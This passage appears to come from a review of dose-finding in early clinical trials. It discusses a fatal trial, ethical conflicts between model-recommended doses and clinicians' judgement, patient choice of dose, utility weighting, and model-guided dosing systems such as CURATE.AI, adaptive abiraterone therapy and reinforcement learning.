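Clinicians can also continue dosing despite a serious warning. In January 2016, the research company Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474 in healthy volunteers in Rennes, France, for the Portuguese drug company Bial. People, not a statistical model, decided the doses. Six volunteers were taking 50 mg a day. On the evening of the fifth day, one went to hospital with neurological symptoms. The other five received their next dose the following morning. The first volunteer died within a week, and four of the others developed neurological symptoms.

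France's social affairs inspectorate, IGAS, found that Biotrial had not made enough enquiries about the first volunteer's condition before giving the others another dose. It also found that Biotrial had not told the others what had happened, so they could not reconsider whether to continue, and had been slow to notify the French medicines agency.

A scientific committee convened by the agency criticised the doses themselves. The previous group had taken 20 mg a day, and much lower doses already blocked the drug's target enzyme almost completely. A standard dose-toxicity model would not have included the enzyme data. It also would not have prevented the next morning's doses, because it recommends a dose for the next cohort and does not determine whether the current cohort should continue treatment.

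## Ethical conflicts between the patient and the trial

In this section, an ethical conflict is a case where the model recommends a dose that is correct by its objective but that a clinician has reason to refuse for a particular patient. This can happen even when the model estimates every risk correctly. Suppose a trial's target is a 25% chance of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), and dose 2 carries exactly that risk. The next patient lives alone, three hours from a hospital, so a severe side effect would be more dangerous for them than for most people. The model still recommends dose 2 because its objective doesn't account for this added danger.

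Better data would remove an estimation error but not an ethical conflict. The model in the Neuenschwander trial made an estimation error when it recommended a higher dose after two DLTs in two patients. No amount of data about the drug would settle what to do for the patient who lives alone. Doctors can't always tell which problem they face. The ssHHT investigators who refused a twelvefold increase may have doubted the estimate, or they may have thought the jump unfair to the next patient even if the estimate was right.

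### Learning for later patients

Early trials have to find the limits of the useful dose range as well as a dose inside it. Kimmelman (2012) points out in *A theoretical framework for early human studies* that this means giving some patients inactive or excessive treatment. He therefore agrees with critics of the idea that the prospect of benefit can justify a phase I trial's risks.

In the ASTIN stroke trial, a computer chose the most informative dose for every patient, even if another dose looked more likely to help. If the treating doctors had known the dose, they would sometimes have had reason to refuse it.

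The continual reassessment method (CRM) causes less conflict of this kind, because it gives each patient the current best guess at the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). Bartroff and Lai (2011), in *Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, propose a compromise. Their design picks the dose that minimises

expected loss for this patient + λ × expected loss for the next patient

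The next patient represents all later patients, and λ sets how much weight they get. A more informative dose now makes the next patient's dose more accurate, which lowers the second term.

Bartroff and Lai simulated trials of fluorouracil in 24 patients with colon cancer, with doses from 140 to 425 mg/m². With λ set to 4, 27% of patients received more than the MTD, compared with 56% under the CRM and 37% under a version of escalation with overdose control whose limit loosens as the trial goes on. The final MTD estimate was also slightly more accurate than with overdose control. Looking ahead therefore helped both the patients in the trial, on average, and later patients.

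However, in about 14% of the moves from one patient to the next, the design went against the latest result, raising the dose after a DLT or lowering it when there was none. The CRM never did this. Bartroff and Lai report both kinds of move as one figure, so the simulation doesn't show how often the dose rose after a DLT. A clinician would have good reason to refuse such an increase if its main purpose was to inform a later patient's dose. They also show how to forbid both kinds of move.

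### Too little or too much in advanced disease

Doctors invited a 56-year-old woman with incurable ovarian cancer to be the first patient, at the lowest dose, in a trial of a drug that no human had taken. They told her that early doses are usually well below the final one. She asked whether she could join later, when higher doses were available. Rosa, Harris and Jayson use her case in *The Best Guess Approach to Phase I Trial Design* to ask whether such trials serve the patients who enter first.

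Starting doses are very low, typically equivalent to a tenth of the dose that kills 10% of rodents, or a third of the lowest dose that causes any toxicity in dogs, depending on which species is more sensitive. This caution protects patients from toxicity but may leave their cancer untreated. *A study of motivations and expectations of patients* gives typical response rates of 4% to 20% in phase I trials and a median survival of six months. Someone who spends two of those months on an inactive dose may not be well enough to try another. A severe side effect could also ruin those two months.

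Rosa and colleagues argue that fully informed patients should be free to choose a dose that is more likely both to work and to harm them. They propose starting trials closer to the doses that suit similar drugs, or letting a patient's own dose rise during the trial. They cite a toxicity death rate of about 0.5% in phase I trials, but those trials used cautious starting doses. They also assume that higher doses work better, which is often false for newer cancer drugs. If every patient could wait for a higher dose, nobody would take the first one.

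At least one trial has let patients choose their own doses. *Study of Cohort-Specific Consent and Patient Control in Phase-I Cancer Trials* (Daugherty, 1998) reports on 29 people with advanced cancer who could pick doses of vinorelbine and paclitaxel within set limits. The trial moved to a new dose only when a patient chose it after hearing the results from all earlier patients. Of the 29, 76% made a choice and 28% took the highest dose available. Their choices changed the cohort sizes and the course of dose escalation. In interviews, these patients did not show a significantly better understanding of the research than patients in conventional trials.

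### Huson's simulation of patient choice

Huson (2012), in *Phase I oncology trials incorporating patient choice of dose*, simulated the effect of such choices on a CRM trial. Each trial had 20 patients, six doses and a target toxicity rate of 20%. It started at the third dose, with a skeleton of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70%. A set share of patients took a dose one level above the model's recommendation. Huson varied that share from none to all and ran 2,000 trials for each setting. The last column below is 100% minus the sum of the two columns before it.

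| Patients choosing one level higher | Trials that found the MTD | Patients with toxicity | Patients at the MTD | Patients below it | Patients above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 21.5% | 33.7% | 32.0% | 34.3% |
| Half | 44.5% | 27.8% | 27.5% | 21.2% | 51.3% |
| All | 42.6% | 34.0% | 21.7% | 10.7% | 67.6% |

The trial found the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) almost as often when everyone chose a higher dose, and the small drop could be due to chance. Letting patients choose *any* higher dose gave similar results, with the toxicity rate reaching 36.7% when everyone chose one. Patients who kept to the recommended dose were no worse off, since their toxicity rate stayed between about 21% and 22% however many others chose a higher dose.

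Huson concludes that trials could offer patients a choice of dose without spoiling the results, and that greater autonomy might be reason enough to do so. But the toxicity rate among patients who choose works out at about 34%, well above the 20% target. When everyone chose the higher dose, the share of patients below the MTD fell by 21 percentage points, but the share above it rose by 33.

The simulation has no measure of whether the drug works, so it can't show that the extra toxicity came with any benefit. It also covers only one set of toxicity rates, and Huson advises rerunning it for each planned trial. In the simulation, the patients who choose higher doses are no different from the others. In a real trial they might be fitter or more desperate, and the model could then recommend the wrong dose for everyone else.

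### When doctor and patient disagree about tolerability

A doctor may grade a patient's diarrhoea as moderate and continue treatment, while the patient finds it unbearable. *Incorporating patient-reported outcomes in dose-finding clinical trials with continuous patient enrollment* (Andrillon, Biard and Lee, 2023) cites evidence that clinicians under-report symptoms and often disagree with patients about whether a side effect is present and how bad it is. It also cites a review of dose-finding trials in which only 16.7% of the publications used patients' reports to inform the recommended dose.

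Their design fits one curve to the DLTs that clinicians report, with a target of 25%, and a separate curve to the toxicities that patients report as dose-limiting, with a target of 35%. The next patient receives the lower of the two doses given by these curves.

The simulations were based on a lymphoma trial that added bortezomib to standard treatment, with 18 patients and five doses. The clinicians' skeleton was 8%, 16%, 25%, 35% and 46%, and the patients' was 13%, 23%, 35%, 47% and 58%, so both initially pointed to dose 3. Suppose the clinicians' reports match their skeleton, but patients report more side effects than expected and a power of 0.8 best fits their reports. The patients' curve then gives 31% at dose 2 and 43% at dose 3, so the next patient takes dose 2. A model that used only the clinicians' reports would recommend dose 3.

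When patients tolerated less than clinicians thought, the design found the right dose in more than 56% of the simulated trials. When the highest dose was the right one, the design chose it 41% of the time, compared with 67% for a model that used only clinicians' reports. The design did worse because a few chance events on either curve can keep the dose low. With 40 patients, it chose the highest dose 60% of the time.

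Collecting patients' reports throughout a trial is a burden, so Andrillon and colleagues also tried using them only for the final recommendation. This exposed more of the trial's own patients to toxic doses, while later patients got the benefit. Neither version helps a patient who would accept *more* toxicity than the doctor would, like the woman with ovarian cancer, because both always choose the lower dose.

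### The argument for the clinician's last word

One answer to all these conflicts is to let the treating clinician decide. The argument runs as follows:

1. A doctor's first duty is to the patient, even when the patient is in a trial.
2. The doctor knows things about this patient that the model doesn't.
3. The patient agreed to take part under a doctor's care and trusts that doctor to change or stop the treatment.
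4. So if the doctor thinks the recommended dose is wrong for this patient, the doctor's decision should stand.

The claim about duty has wide support. *Taking the principle of the primacy of the human being seriously* states that the physician-researcher's primary duty is to act in the patient's best medical interest. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* adds that an ethics committee's approval of a trial doesn't fully fulfil the duty of care, which also depends on clinical judgement. But investigators also have a duty as scientists. *The clinical investigator-subject relationship* explains that following the protocol in placebo-controlled trials can conflict with giving the best care.

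The ethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argue that investigators don't owe trial participants the same therapeutic obligation that doctors owe patients in ordinary care. By contrast, Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, point to the growing overlap between research and treatment in cancer care, where leading professional groups want trials to be part of treatment decisions.

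In later trials, doctors can often reconcile their duties to the patient and to the trial through equipoise, uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Heynemann and colleagues agree with the usual view that first-in-human trials don't have to meet that condition. This leaves more to the individual doctor's judgment in phase I. Even a limited duty to protect the patient from avoidable harm would justify refusing a dose, but not replacing it with whatever dose the doctor prefers.

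The claim that clinicians know the patient is convincing for the treating doctor but not for a safety review committee. The committee chooses a dose for the next cohort, whose members may not have enrolled yet, and it sees only patients' records. It can still override the model because of what has happened across the trial. The treating doctor, by contrast, may have seen only one or two people take the drug if the trial is spread over several hospitals.

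Consent supports the argument less than it seems to. *Decision-making and autonomy among participants in early-phase cancer immunotherapy trials* reports interviews with 21 patients, whose sense of having a choice depended partly on trust and on being able to withdraw. But they had also consented to a protocol, including its rules for choosing doses. If consent gives anyone the final decision, it is the patient. The woman with ovarian cancer wanted a higher dose than her doctors were offering, so an appeal to her wishes would not have supported their judgement.

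Exceptions that are good for the patients who receive them also affect other people. Suppose half the eligible patients are frail and have a 40% risk of a DLT at some dose, while the rest have a 10% risk, so the average is 25%. If doctors reduce the dose for every frail patient, only the others take it in full, and the DLT rate observed at that dose will be near 10%. The model may then recommend a higher dose, which frail patients could later receive in this trial or the next. Recording the dose each patient actually took doesn't prevent this, because a standard model has no information about who was frail.

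Doctors who reject recommended doses only in favour of lower ones may also leave patients undertreated. Simulations in *Escalation strategies for combination therapy Phase I trials* give a rough idea of how much caution can delay reaching the target toxicity level. In one scenario, a trial took about 20 patients to reach it when the rules forbade raising both drugs at once, compared with about 10 under looser rules, so more patients received too little. The looser rules overshot the target further when the drugs were unexpectedly toxic. This evidence is indirect because the delay came from a protocol rule, not from doctors' refusals.

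The argument justifies letting a doctor delay, reduce or withhold one patient's dose, but not giving that patient more than the protocol allows or changing the dose for the whole cohort. Most protocols already set these limits.

### Writing the ethical weights into the model

Designers can settle some of these conflicts in advance by specifying in the model how bad each kind of mistake is. The plain CRM treats a dose with a toxicity rate 10 percentage points above the target as being as bad as one 10 points below. *Current issues in dose-finding designs* (Thall, Garrett-Mayer and colleagues, 2024) points out that, with a 30% target, the CRM ranks a dose with a 40% toxicity rate above one with a 1% rate. That ranking makes sense only if the less toxic dose is much less likely to work.

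Escalation with overdose control makes overdosing count for more. Bartroff and Lai write out the penalty, in which ω is a number below one half:

penalty for an underdose = ω × (MTD − dose)

penalty for an overdose = (1 − ω) × (dose − MTD)

With ω at 0.25, the penalty is 7.5 for a dose 10 mg above the MTD and 2.5 for a dose 10 mg below it. Raising the dose by 1 mg adds 0.75 to the penalty if the dose is already above the MTD and subtracts 0.25 if it is still below. The expected increase and decrease are equal when there is a 25% probability that the dose is above the MTD. A team that adopts a 25% limit on the chance of exceeding the MTD is therefore treating an overdose as three times as bad as an underdose of the same size, perhaps without noticing. A limit of one third would treat it as twice as bad.

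The result also depends on how the design measures an overdose. Ten extra milligrams may barely change the risk for one drug and double it for another, so it seems more sensible to penalise excess risk rather than excess dose. Bartroff and Lai tried this in the fluorouracil simulations. The share of patients treated above the MTD fell to 17.5%, but the final estimates of the MTD were on average 50 mg/m² too low. In one scenario where the true MTD was 404 mg/m², the estimate was about 152 mg/m² too low, and only 10% of patients had a DLT when the target was 33%. A penalty that looks more ethical can therefore leave most of a trial's patients undertreated. The rule in *Improving safety of the continual reassessment method via a modified allocation rule* uses one extra parameter to set the balance between accuracy and the number of patients on overly toxic doses.

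None of these penalties includes whether the drug works. Designs that do include it need clinicians to say how much toxicity a given benefit is worth, and the answers can be hard to turn into a formula. Hall, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty*, describe what happened when they planned a trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They first considered EffTox, a design that draws lines through combinations of response and toxicity that clinicians rate as equally good. The clinical team named three such combinations:

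- a 40% response rate with no toxicity
- a 60% response rate with 40% toxicity
- a 100% response rate with 50% toxicity

The curve through these points didn't match the team's preferences elsewhere. When the statisticians showed the clinicians two acceptable combinations on the same line, the clinicians strongly preferred the one with the higher response rate. In simulations, the design also tended to stay at low doses when one of the two highest doses was best.

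A simpler method scores the four possible combinations of response and toxicity. In one version, a response without toxicity scores 1, a response with toxicity 0.5, neither 0.3, and toxicity without a response 0. If response and toxicity are independent, a dose with a 60% response rate and 20% toxicity has an expected score of 0.64. So does a dose with an 81% response rate and 50% toxicity. The myeloma team strongly preferred the less toxic of such equally scored doses.

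Hall and colleagues suspect that clinicians judge a dose against a reference point. Their design uses two reference points, the response rate of current treatment and the target toxicity level, and gives a loss twice the weight of a gain of the same size. In their simulations, the reference points were 50% and 35%. To find the weights, the statistician asks about gambles, such as what guaranteed response rate would be as good as an even chance of 40% or 60%. The simulation results were promising when the candidate doses were close to the limits of what the team would accept. Hall and colleagues wanted to replace the usual safety rules with these weights, but they kept a ban on skipping untested doses and a separate rule for stopping the trial.

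Weights like these settle the trade-off for an average patient. Thall and colleagues mention a kidney cancer design that varies the weights with each patient's prognosis, but two people with the same prognosis may still want different trade-offs. Doctors also have to notice when the agreed weights give a result that nobody intended, as the myeloma team did. According to pharmaphorum's *Dose optimisation in oncology*, teams still often compare doses informally, using separate analyses of benefit, safety and tolerability that are hard to reconcile.

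### Reviewers' own interests

Many members of a safety review committee work for the sponsor or treat patients in the trial, and their interests don't always align. Rosa and colleagues note that severe toxicity in a first-in-human trial could delay a drug and lead to lawsuits. A company can therefore have a commercial reason to keep early doses low, even when patients in the trial would accept more risk.

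Thall and colleagues write that companies have little reason to re-examine a dose after approval unless a regulator makes them. Their example is capecitabine, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 1998 at 1,250 mg/m² twice a day. In a survey published in 2022, 41% of oncologists who used it for breast or gastrointestinal cancer said they regularly started patients on less. A starting dose of 1,000 mg/m² for metastatic breast cancer was added to the label in December 2022. The long delay is consistent with their claim, but it doesn't show what caused the delay.

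Investigators who enrol their own patients may want the trial to succeed, and those patients may find it hard to say no to their own doctor or may mistake the research for treatment. *Research imperative* (Trachtman, 2019) describes these concerns but argues that inviting one's own patient into an approved trial may be the best care available. It is an opinion paper and doesn't test whether such investigators make worse decisions.

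There is little evidence that competing interests change dose decisions. Clinicians under-report symptoms, possibly because they want to keep escalating the dose, but haste would explain it just as well. Biotrial may have had a commercial reason to keep dosing volunteers in the fatal BIA 10-2474 trial, which it ran for a client, but the inspectors' findings don't establish that it continued because of money. A stronger test would be to give sponsor physicians and outside doctors the same trial data and compare the doses they choose.

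## Models that set schedules or learn a dosing policy

The designs described so far recommend one dose for the next cohort. Some newer models also recommend when patients should take the drug, and others adjust a single patient's dose at every visit. Clinicians then have more options to consider, often in less time, and fewer comparable patients to check a recommendation against.

Choosing a schedule as well as a dose is harder because schedules have no natural order. The continual reassessment method (CRM) assumes that risk rises with the dose, but nobody can say in advance whether 100 mg once a week is riskier than 50 mg twice a week. In the gemcitabine transplant trial, a curve based on total dose could not have predicted the skin damage that followed the switch to a three-day schedule. Some phase I trials now look for a dose and a schedule together, including a trial of the cancer drugs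 M1774 and niraparib.

The number of possible schedules grows quickly with the number of dosing decisions. If a patient can take one of three daily doses and the doctor may change the dose every week, a four-week cycle has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible schedules. A monthly choice between giving and withholding a drug has almost 17 million possible sequences over two years. A trial can test only a few of these, so recommendations about the rest depend on the model's assumptions.

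A safety review committee can compare the number of dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) among six patients at one dose with the number the model predicted. A doctor who changes one patient's dose every month has no group of patients to use for such a comparison. If the patient gets worse, the doctor can't tell whether another dose would have worked better or the disease would have progressed anyway.

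Several of the systems in this section exist only in simulations or in analyses of old records.

| System | What the model proposes | Has it guided treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive abiraterone therapy | When to pause and restart a prostate cancer drug | Yes, in small trials |
| Evolutionary Tumor Board | Treatment sequences for individual cancer patients | Yes, as advice to their doctors |
| CURATE.AI | One patient's next dose | Yes, in small trials without control groups |
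| Precision Dose-Finding | A dose for each new patient, based on how their body handles the drug | No, only simulated |
| Reinforcement learning for phase I trials | The next cohort's dose, chosen with later cohorts in mind | No, only simulated |
| Oxytocin design | The upper or lower part of a dose range during labour | No, only past records and simulations |
| Rule editing for dialysis patients | Rules linking an anaemia drug to blood counts | No, only past records |

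### Pausing and restarting abiraterone

Doctors usually give a drug for advanced cancer continuously until it stops working. In adaptive therapy they pause it while it still works, so that drug-sensitive cancer cells survive and compete with resistant ones. The best-known trials used abiraterone, which blocks testosterone production, in men with advanced prostate cancer. Doctors tracked prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood that roughly reflects the amount of cancer. They stopped abiraterone once PSA fell to half its pretreatment value, restarted it when PSA returned to its pretreatment value, and repeated the cycle until the cancer progressed.

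The rule came from a model of tumour growth. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, modelled three types of cancer cell that differ in how they depend on testosterone. A simpler version with two types shows why a pause might help. If S is the number of sensitive cells, R the number of resistant cells and K the most cells the body can support, then

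growth of the resistant cells = r × R × (1 − (S + R) / K)

where r is their growth rate without competition. As the drug kills sensitive cells, the last factor gets larger and the resistant cells multiply faster. Take an invented tumour of 80 units, 5 of them resistant, with K at 100 and PSA proportional to the tumour's size.

| Situation | Tumour size | Growth of resistant cells, as a share of the maximum |
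|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 80 | 20% |
| PSA at 80% of its starting value | 64 | 36% |
| PSA at 50% of its starting value | 40 | 60% |
| Almost all sensitive cells dead | 5 | 95% |

By this reasoning, doctors should stop the drug earlier than they did in the trials. The simulations in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, which reports the later results, favoured stopping when PSA fell by 20%. The investigators kept the threshold at a 50% fall because stopping earlier would have required more tests and clinic visits, which would have cost more, and patients might have missed some of them.

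In the 2017 interim results, 10 of 11 patients were still cycling on and off treatment, and the median time to progression was at least 27 months. They had taken less than half the standard cumulative dose. The later report compares 17 men on adaptive therapy with 16 who took abiraterone continuously. The median time to progression was 33.5 months with adaptive therapy and 14.3 months with continuous treatment, and median survival was 58.5 and 31.3 months, respectively.

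These differences are large, but the men chose their own treatment. Those willing to pause a drug that was working may have been healthier or had slower-growing cancers, and 33 patients are too few to adjust for that. The trials also didn't compare the PSA rule with a fixed timetable of pauses, so they can't show how much the model contributed.

Zhang and colleagues use their model to explain why an earlier trial of intermittent hormone therapy, which began with eight months at the maximum dose, failed to prevent resistance. In their simulation of that trial, resistance evolved just as it would under continuous treatment, which matched the trial's result. This supports the model, though explaining a known result is easier than predicting a new one. The later abiraterone data showed that one of the model's main quantities, the ratio describing how strongly sensitive and resistant cells suppress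 each other, was two to three times the pre-trial estimate. Doctors following the PSA rule could not have noticed this discrepancy, because the rule doesn't use that ratio.

The doctors had little to review in these trials, since the modelling was finished before they treated anyone and the same two thresholds applied to every patient. A doctor could still have good reason to end a pause early, for example if a patient developed bone pain while his PSA was low, because some prostate cancers progress without raising PSA.

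Adaptive therapy also requires doctors to step in when treatment is going well. According to *Treatment of evolving cancers will require dynamic decision support*, a shrinking tumour can be a reason to treat harder, in the hope of a cure, or to reduce treatment and preserve the drug-sensitive cells. A tumour-growth model can estimate the consequences of each option, but the patient and doctor have to decide which goal to pursue.

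*Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic* reports that several trials in other cancers and with other drugs have started in recent years. The PSA rule may not suit every cancer. *Can evolutionary therapy be applied in non-small cell lung cancer?* fits 26 tumour-growth models to data from lung cancer patients who took erlotinib. In simulations with the best-fitting model, the abiraterone trials' rule extends the median time to progression from 24.8 to 42.3 months, but nobody in the dataset received adaptive therapy. An earlier model without competition between cells also fitted the data well, but in that model the rule makes outcomes worse. A doctor who knew only that both models fitted past patients' data well could not choose between their opposite recommendations.

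### The Evolutionary Tumor Board

Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, which ran the abiraterone trials, also has an Evolutionary Tumor Board, where oncologists, mathematicians and evolutionary biologists discuss one patient at a time. The modellers simulate possible treatment sequences, and the patient's own doctor decides whether to use one. Doctors help shape these proposals, so a doctor's decision to follow one is not an independent check on the model. A refusal may be more informative if the board records the reason.

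It is difficult to fit a model to one patient in time to help. Mark Robertson-Tessi and Sandy Anderson, who build such models, explain in *A survey of open questions in adaptive therapy* that the first follow-up scan often comes 6 to 12 weeks after treatment starts. A model may need several scans to describe how the tumour is responding, and by then the cancer may have progressed. Early forecasts therefore rely mainly on assumptions and data from other patients, and the doctor has little evidence from this patient with which to dispute them.

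### CURATE.AI

CURATE.AI, a dosing platform developed at the National University of Singapore, fits a curve to one patient's own results:

change in a blood marker = a + b × dose + c × dose²

The patient first tries at least three different doses. The software uses the results to find a, b and c, then recommends whichever dose in the doctor's chosen range has the best predicted result. It updates the curve with each new result.

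*Personalized dose selection for the first Waldenström macroglobulinemia patient* (Blasiak, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes an 80-year-old man with a rare blood cancer who took ibrutinib for 26 four-week cycles. The marker was IgM, the antibody his cancer overproduced. His doctors kept the total dose per cycle between 50% and 100% of the standard amount and could change that range at any time.

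The doctors considered CURATE.AI relevant in 23 of the 26 cycles and accepted 22 of its 23 recommendations. The software had been recommending doses two cycles at a time, and they overrode its dose for cycle 25, the second of one such pair, because they decided before it began that the patient could now tolerate more. They also adjusted his dose partway through four cycles, so he didn't always take the accepted dose for the whole cycle.

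The 96% acceptance rate is hard to interpret. From cycle 14 on, the recommendations mostly matched the standard dose adjusted for what the patient could tolerate, so the doctors seldom had to change their minds to accept one. The doctors were also co-investigators and had helped build the patient's dataset. The patient's haemoglobin rose from 6.5 to between 10 and 11 g/dL, but his IgM fell by only 11%, too little for even a minor response. Without a comparison patient, neither result shows whether the recommended doses were better than standard ones.

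A doctor also can't check the initial curve against the three results used to fit it, because a curve with three unknowns passes exactly through any three points, however unreliable they are. For example, if a hypothetical patient's IgM fell by 2 g/L at 50% of the standard dose, by 5 g/L at 75% and by 4 g/L at the full dose, the curve would match all three results even if one of them was wrong.

| Fall in IgM at the full dose | Recommended dose |
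|---|---|
| 1.8 g/L | 75% |
| 4.0 g/L | 81% |
| 6.2 g/L | 100% |

The first and last rows show the effect of changing one reading by 2.2 g/L, the median size of CURATE.AI's prediction errors in the real patient's later cycles. His IgM could move much further. After the first week of cycle two it was 21.1 g/L below its starting level, and a week later it was almost back to its level before the cycle. A blood test on a different day could have produced a very different curve.

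CURATE.AI has also guided chemotherapy for ten patients with advanced solid tumours. NUS Medicine's *Right patient, right dose, right time* (2025), a statement from the developers' medical school, reports a 97.2% acceptance rate but gives no reasons for the refusals. Some patients received doses about 20% lower on average. Clinical Research News' *AI Platform Could Aid Precision Dosing for Multiple Conditions* (2025) reports that three clinician-investigators received the recommendations through a research coordinator.

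The trial's protocol, *Personalised, Rational, Efficacy-Driven Cancer Drug Dosing via an Artificial Intelligence SystEm (PRECISE)*, lists doctors' adherence to the recommendations among the feasibility measures that would help decide whether to run a larger trial. The doctors who accepted or refused each dose were investigators in a study that counted acceptance as a success. There is no evidence that this swayed them, but independent doctors would be a better test. In *Physicians' Perspectives on AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study, doctors and medical students were generally positive about CURATE.AI and hoped it would make patients' responses more predictable.

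*Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes* (Sumner, Motani and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors disagreed with the platform more often, though this is indirect evidence about cancer trials. The study recruited 18 patients, but only three reached the stage where the software could recommend doses. Most patients had stable conditions, and their doctors seemed reluctant to make more dose changes than usual. A model that learns from dose changes gets little data from a patient who is doing well on one dose.

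Two patients received usable recommendations. One patient's doctor prescribed the recommended 7.5 mg of amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, at all four visits. The other patient's recommendation was 36 to 38 units of insulin, but the doctor gave 34 units at three visits and 38 at the fourth. Sumner and colleagues don't report why the doctor gave less than recommended at three visits. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, so the doctor may have been cautious.

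The recommendations also depended on which measurements the researchers used. For the patient on amlodipine, one method using clinic readings gave 10 mg at three of the four visits, while the methods that added home readings gave 7.5 mg at all four. The team chose the dose that most methods supported. A doctor who received only that final dose would not have known that the methods disagreed.

### Dosing from individual drug levels

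Two patients can take the same dose and have very different amounts of drug in their blood. Lee and Ji (2025), in *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data*, propose a trial that takes this into account. They have only simulated it. The first 21 patients enter in cohorts, much as in a CRM trial. Each of the last nine then receives a dose based on their own predicted risk:

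exposure = dose / (V × k)

log-odds of a DLT = β₀ + β₁ × log(exposure)

V is the volume through which the drug spreads in the patient's body, and k is how quickly the body eliminates it. The table covers two patients, one with V = 4 and k = 3 and another who eliminates the drug half as fast. It uses β₀ = −3 and β₁ = 1.5, which come from one of the simulated scenarios.

| Dose | DLT risk, k = 3 | DLT risk, k = 1.5 |
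|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7% | 16% |
| 30 | 16% | 36% |
| 60 | 36% | 61% |
| 90 | 51% | 74% |

With a target of 30%, the design gives the first patient 60 and the second 30. A doctor can improve these recommendations by checking their inputs, for example, by noticing that a patient has just started another medicine that slows elimination of the trial drug.

The safety rules are weaker in the second stage. The trial can't skip a dose when escalating in the first stage, but in the second, the design excludes a dose only if there is at least a 95% probability that its average DLT rate exceeds the target. After two DLTs in three patients, that probability is about 91%, so the dose stays available. A dose that nobody has taken also stays available, because its probability is about 52%. A patient who eliminates the drug quickly could therefore be the first person to take the highest dose, and a doctor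 would have good reason to refuse it.

Lee and Ji report that the design was safer and more precise than the CRM in simulations. A real trial would be a harder test, because they generated the simulated patients from the same equations that the design uses to choose doses, and they assumed that doctors can measure or reliably predict V and k for each new patient.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, software learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for every possible situation. Designers specify the information available (the state), the possible choices (the actions) and a score for what happens (the reward), and the software searches for the policy with the highest total reward over time. Because later rewards count, the policy may choose a dose that looks slightly worse today if it leads to better doses later. Software can learn a game by making millions of mistakes,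 but dosing mistakes could harm patients, so researchers use simulated patients or past records instead.

Lee (2026), in *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees*, describes a phase I trial in these terms and tests it only in simulations. The state includes the model's current beliefs about the drug, the number of patients and DLTs so far, and the last dose. The action is the next cohort's dose. The policy tries to minimise a total penalty:

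penalty = w₁ × DLTs + w₂ × patients treated above the MTD + w₃ × relative error in the final dose

The trial's last dose is its estimate of the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). The weights can change the recommendation, for example when one cohort of three remains and two doses satisfy the overdose limit.

| | Lower dose | Higher dose |
|---|---|---|
| DLT risk per patient | 15% | 20% |
| Probability of exceeding the MTD | 10% | 20% |
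| Expected error in the final dose | 30% | 20% |
| Penalty with w₁ = w₂ = 1 | 0.75 + 0.30 × w₃ | 1.20 + 0.20 × w₃ |

The policy chooses the higher dose if w₃ is above 4.5. A committee that doesn't know the weights can't tell whether the model recommended the higher dose because the drug looks safer or because its designers put a high value on an accurate final answer.

Lee adds safety constraints that no reward can outweigh. The probability of overdosing must stay below a limit, the dose can rise by at most 3.5 units between cohorts, and the trial stops once more than four patients have had DLTs. The main simulations also forbid any dose reduction, so if new DLTs raise the current dose's probability of overdosing above the limit, the next cohort still receives that dose. The software records an exception, and the simulated trial continues until five patients have had DLTs or the planned 45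 have enrolled. A clinician should refuse to treat another cohort at that dose. Users can turn off the ban on reductions in Lee's software.

The cap on increases also limits how far the dose can rise during a trial. A trial of 45 patients in cohorts of three has at most 14 increases, so the dose can rise by no more than 49 units. Each time a committee repeats a dose out of caution, that maximum falls by 3.5 units, and the trial may run out of patients before it reaches the MTD.

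Lee proves that, under certain conditions, a policy that looks ahead has an expected penalty no higher than that of ordinary overdose control. The proof relies on the model's own probabilities, so the result would not protect patients from an overconfident curve like the one in the Neuenschwander trial.

### Splitting the decision in the oxytocin design

With most of these systems, the doctor receives a finished dose to accept or refuse. Zhu, Qiu and Zhou (2026), in *Optimizing Real-Time Oxytocin Administration to Prevent Postpartum Hemorrhage*, divide the decision differently. Oxytocin strengthens contractions during labour and helps to prevent heavy bleeding after birth. Their proposal has three steps:

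1. The doctor sets an acceptable dose range for a short period ahead and a threshold within it.
2. The algorithm follows the labour and recommends either the part of the range below the threshold or the part at or above it.
3. The doctor picks a dose from that part.

Suppose the doctor sets a range of 2 to 8 milliunits a minute with a threshold of 4. If the algorithm recommends the upper part, the doctor can choose any rate from 4 to 8. The doctor sets a new range when the period ends. Zhu and colleagues want to spare staff constant bedside monitoring and frequent manual changes.

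The algorithm doesn't predict the best dose directly. It calculates how readily the woman should switch between the two parts:

switching rate = exp(η₁ + η₂ × BMI + η₃ × dilation / 10 + η₄ × time since last switch / 20)

BMI is the woman's body mass index on a standardised scale, and dilation is how far her cervix has opened. Zhu and colleagues estimated η from the records of 1,000 women at five hospitals. With a threshold of 4, η₂ is 1.189, so raising BMI by one standard deviation multiplies the switching rate by e^1.189, or about 3.3. In the hospitals' actual practice, the same increase multiplied the rate by about 1.5.

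Zhu and colleagues conclude that heavier women need higher doses sooner. But the formula doesn't include which part of the range a woman is in, so a heavier woman would move to the upper part sooner and also move back down sooner. The policy is also random by design, because the formula sets the probability of a switch at each moment. Two women with identical records could receive different recommendations, and a doctor reviewing a recommendation couldn't tell whether it reflected the patient's condition or chance.

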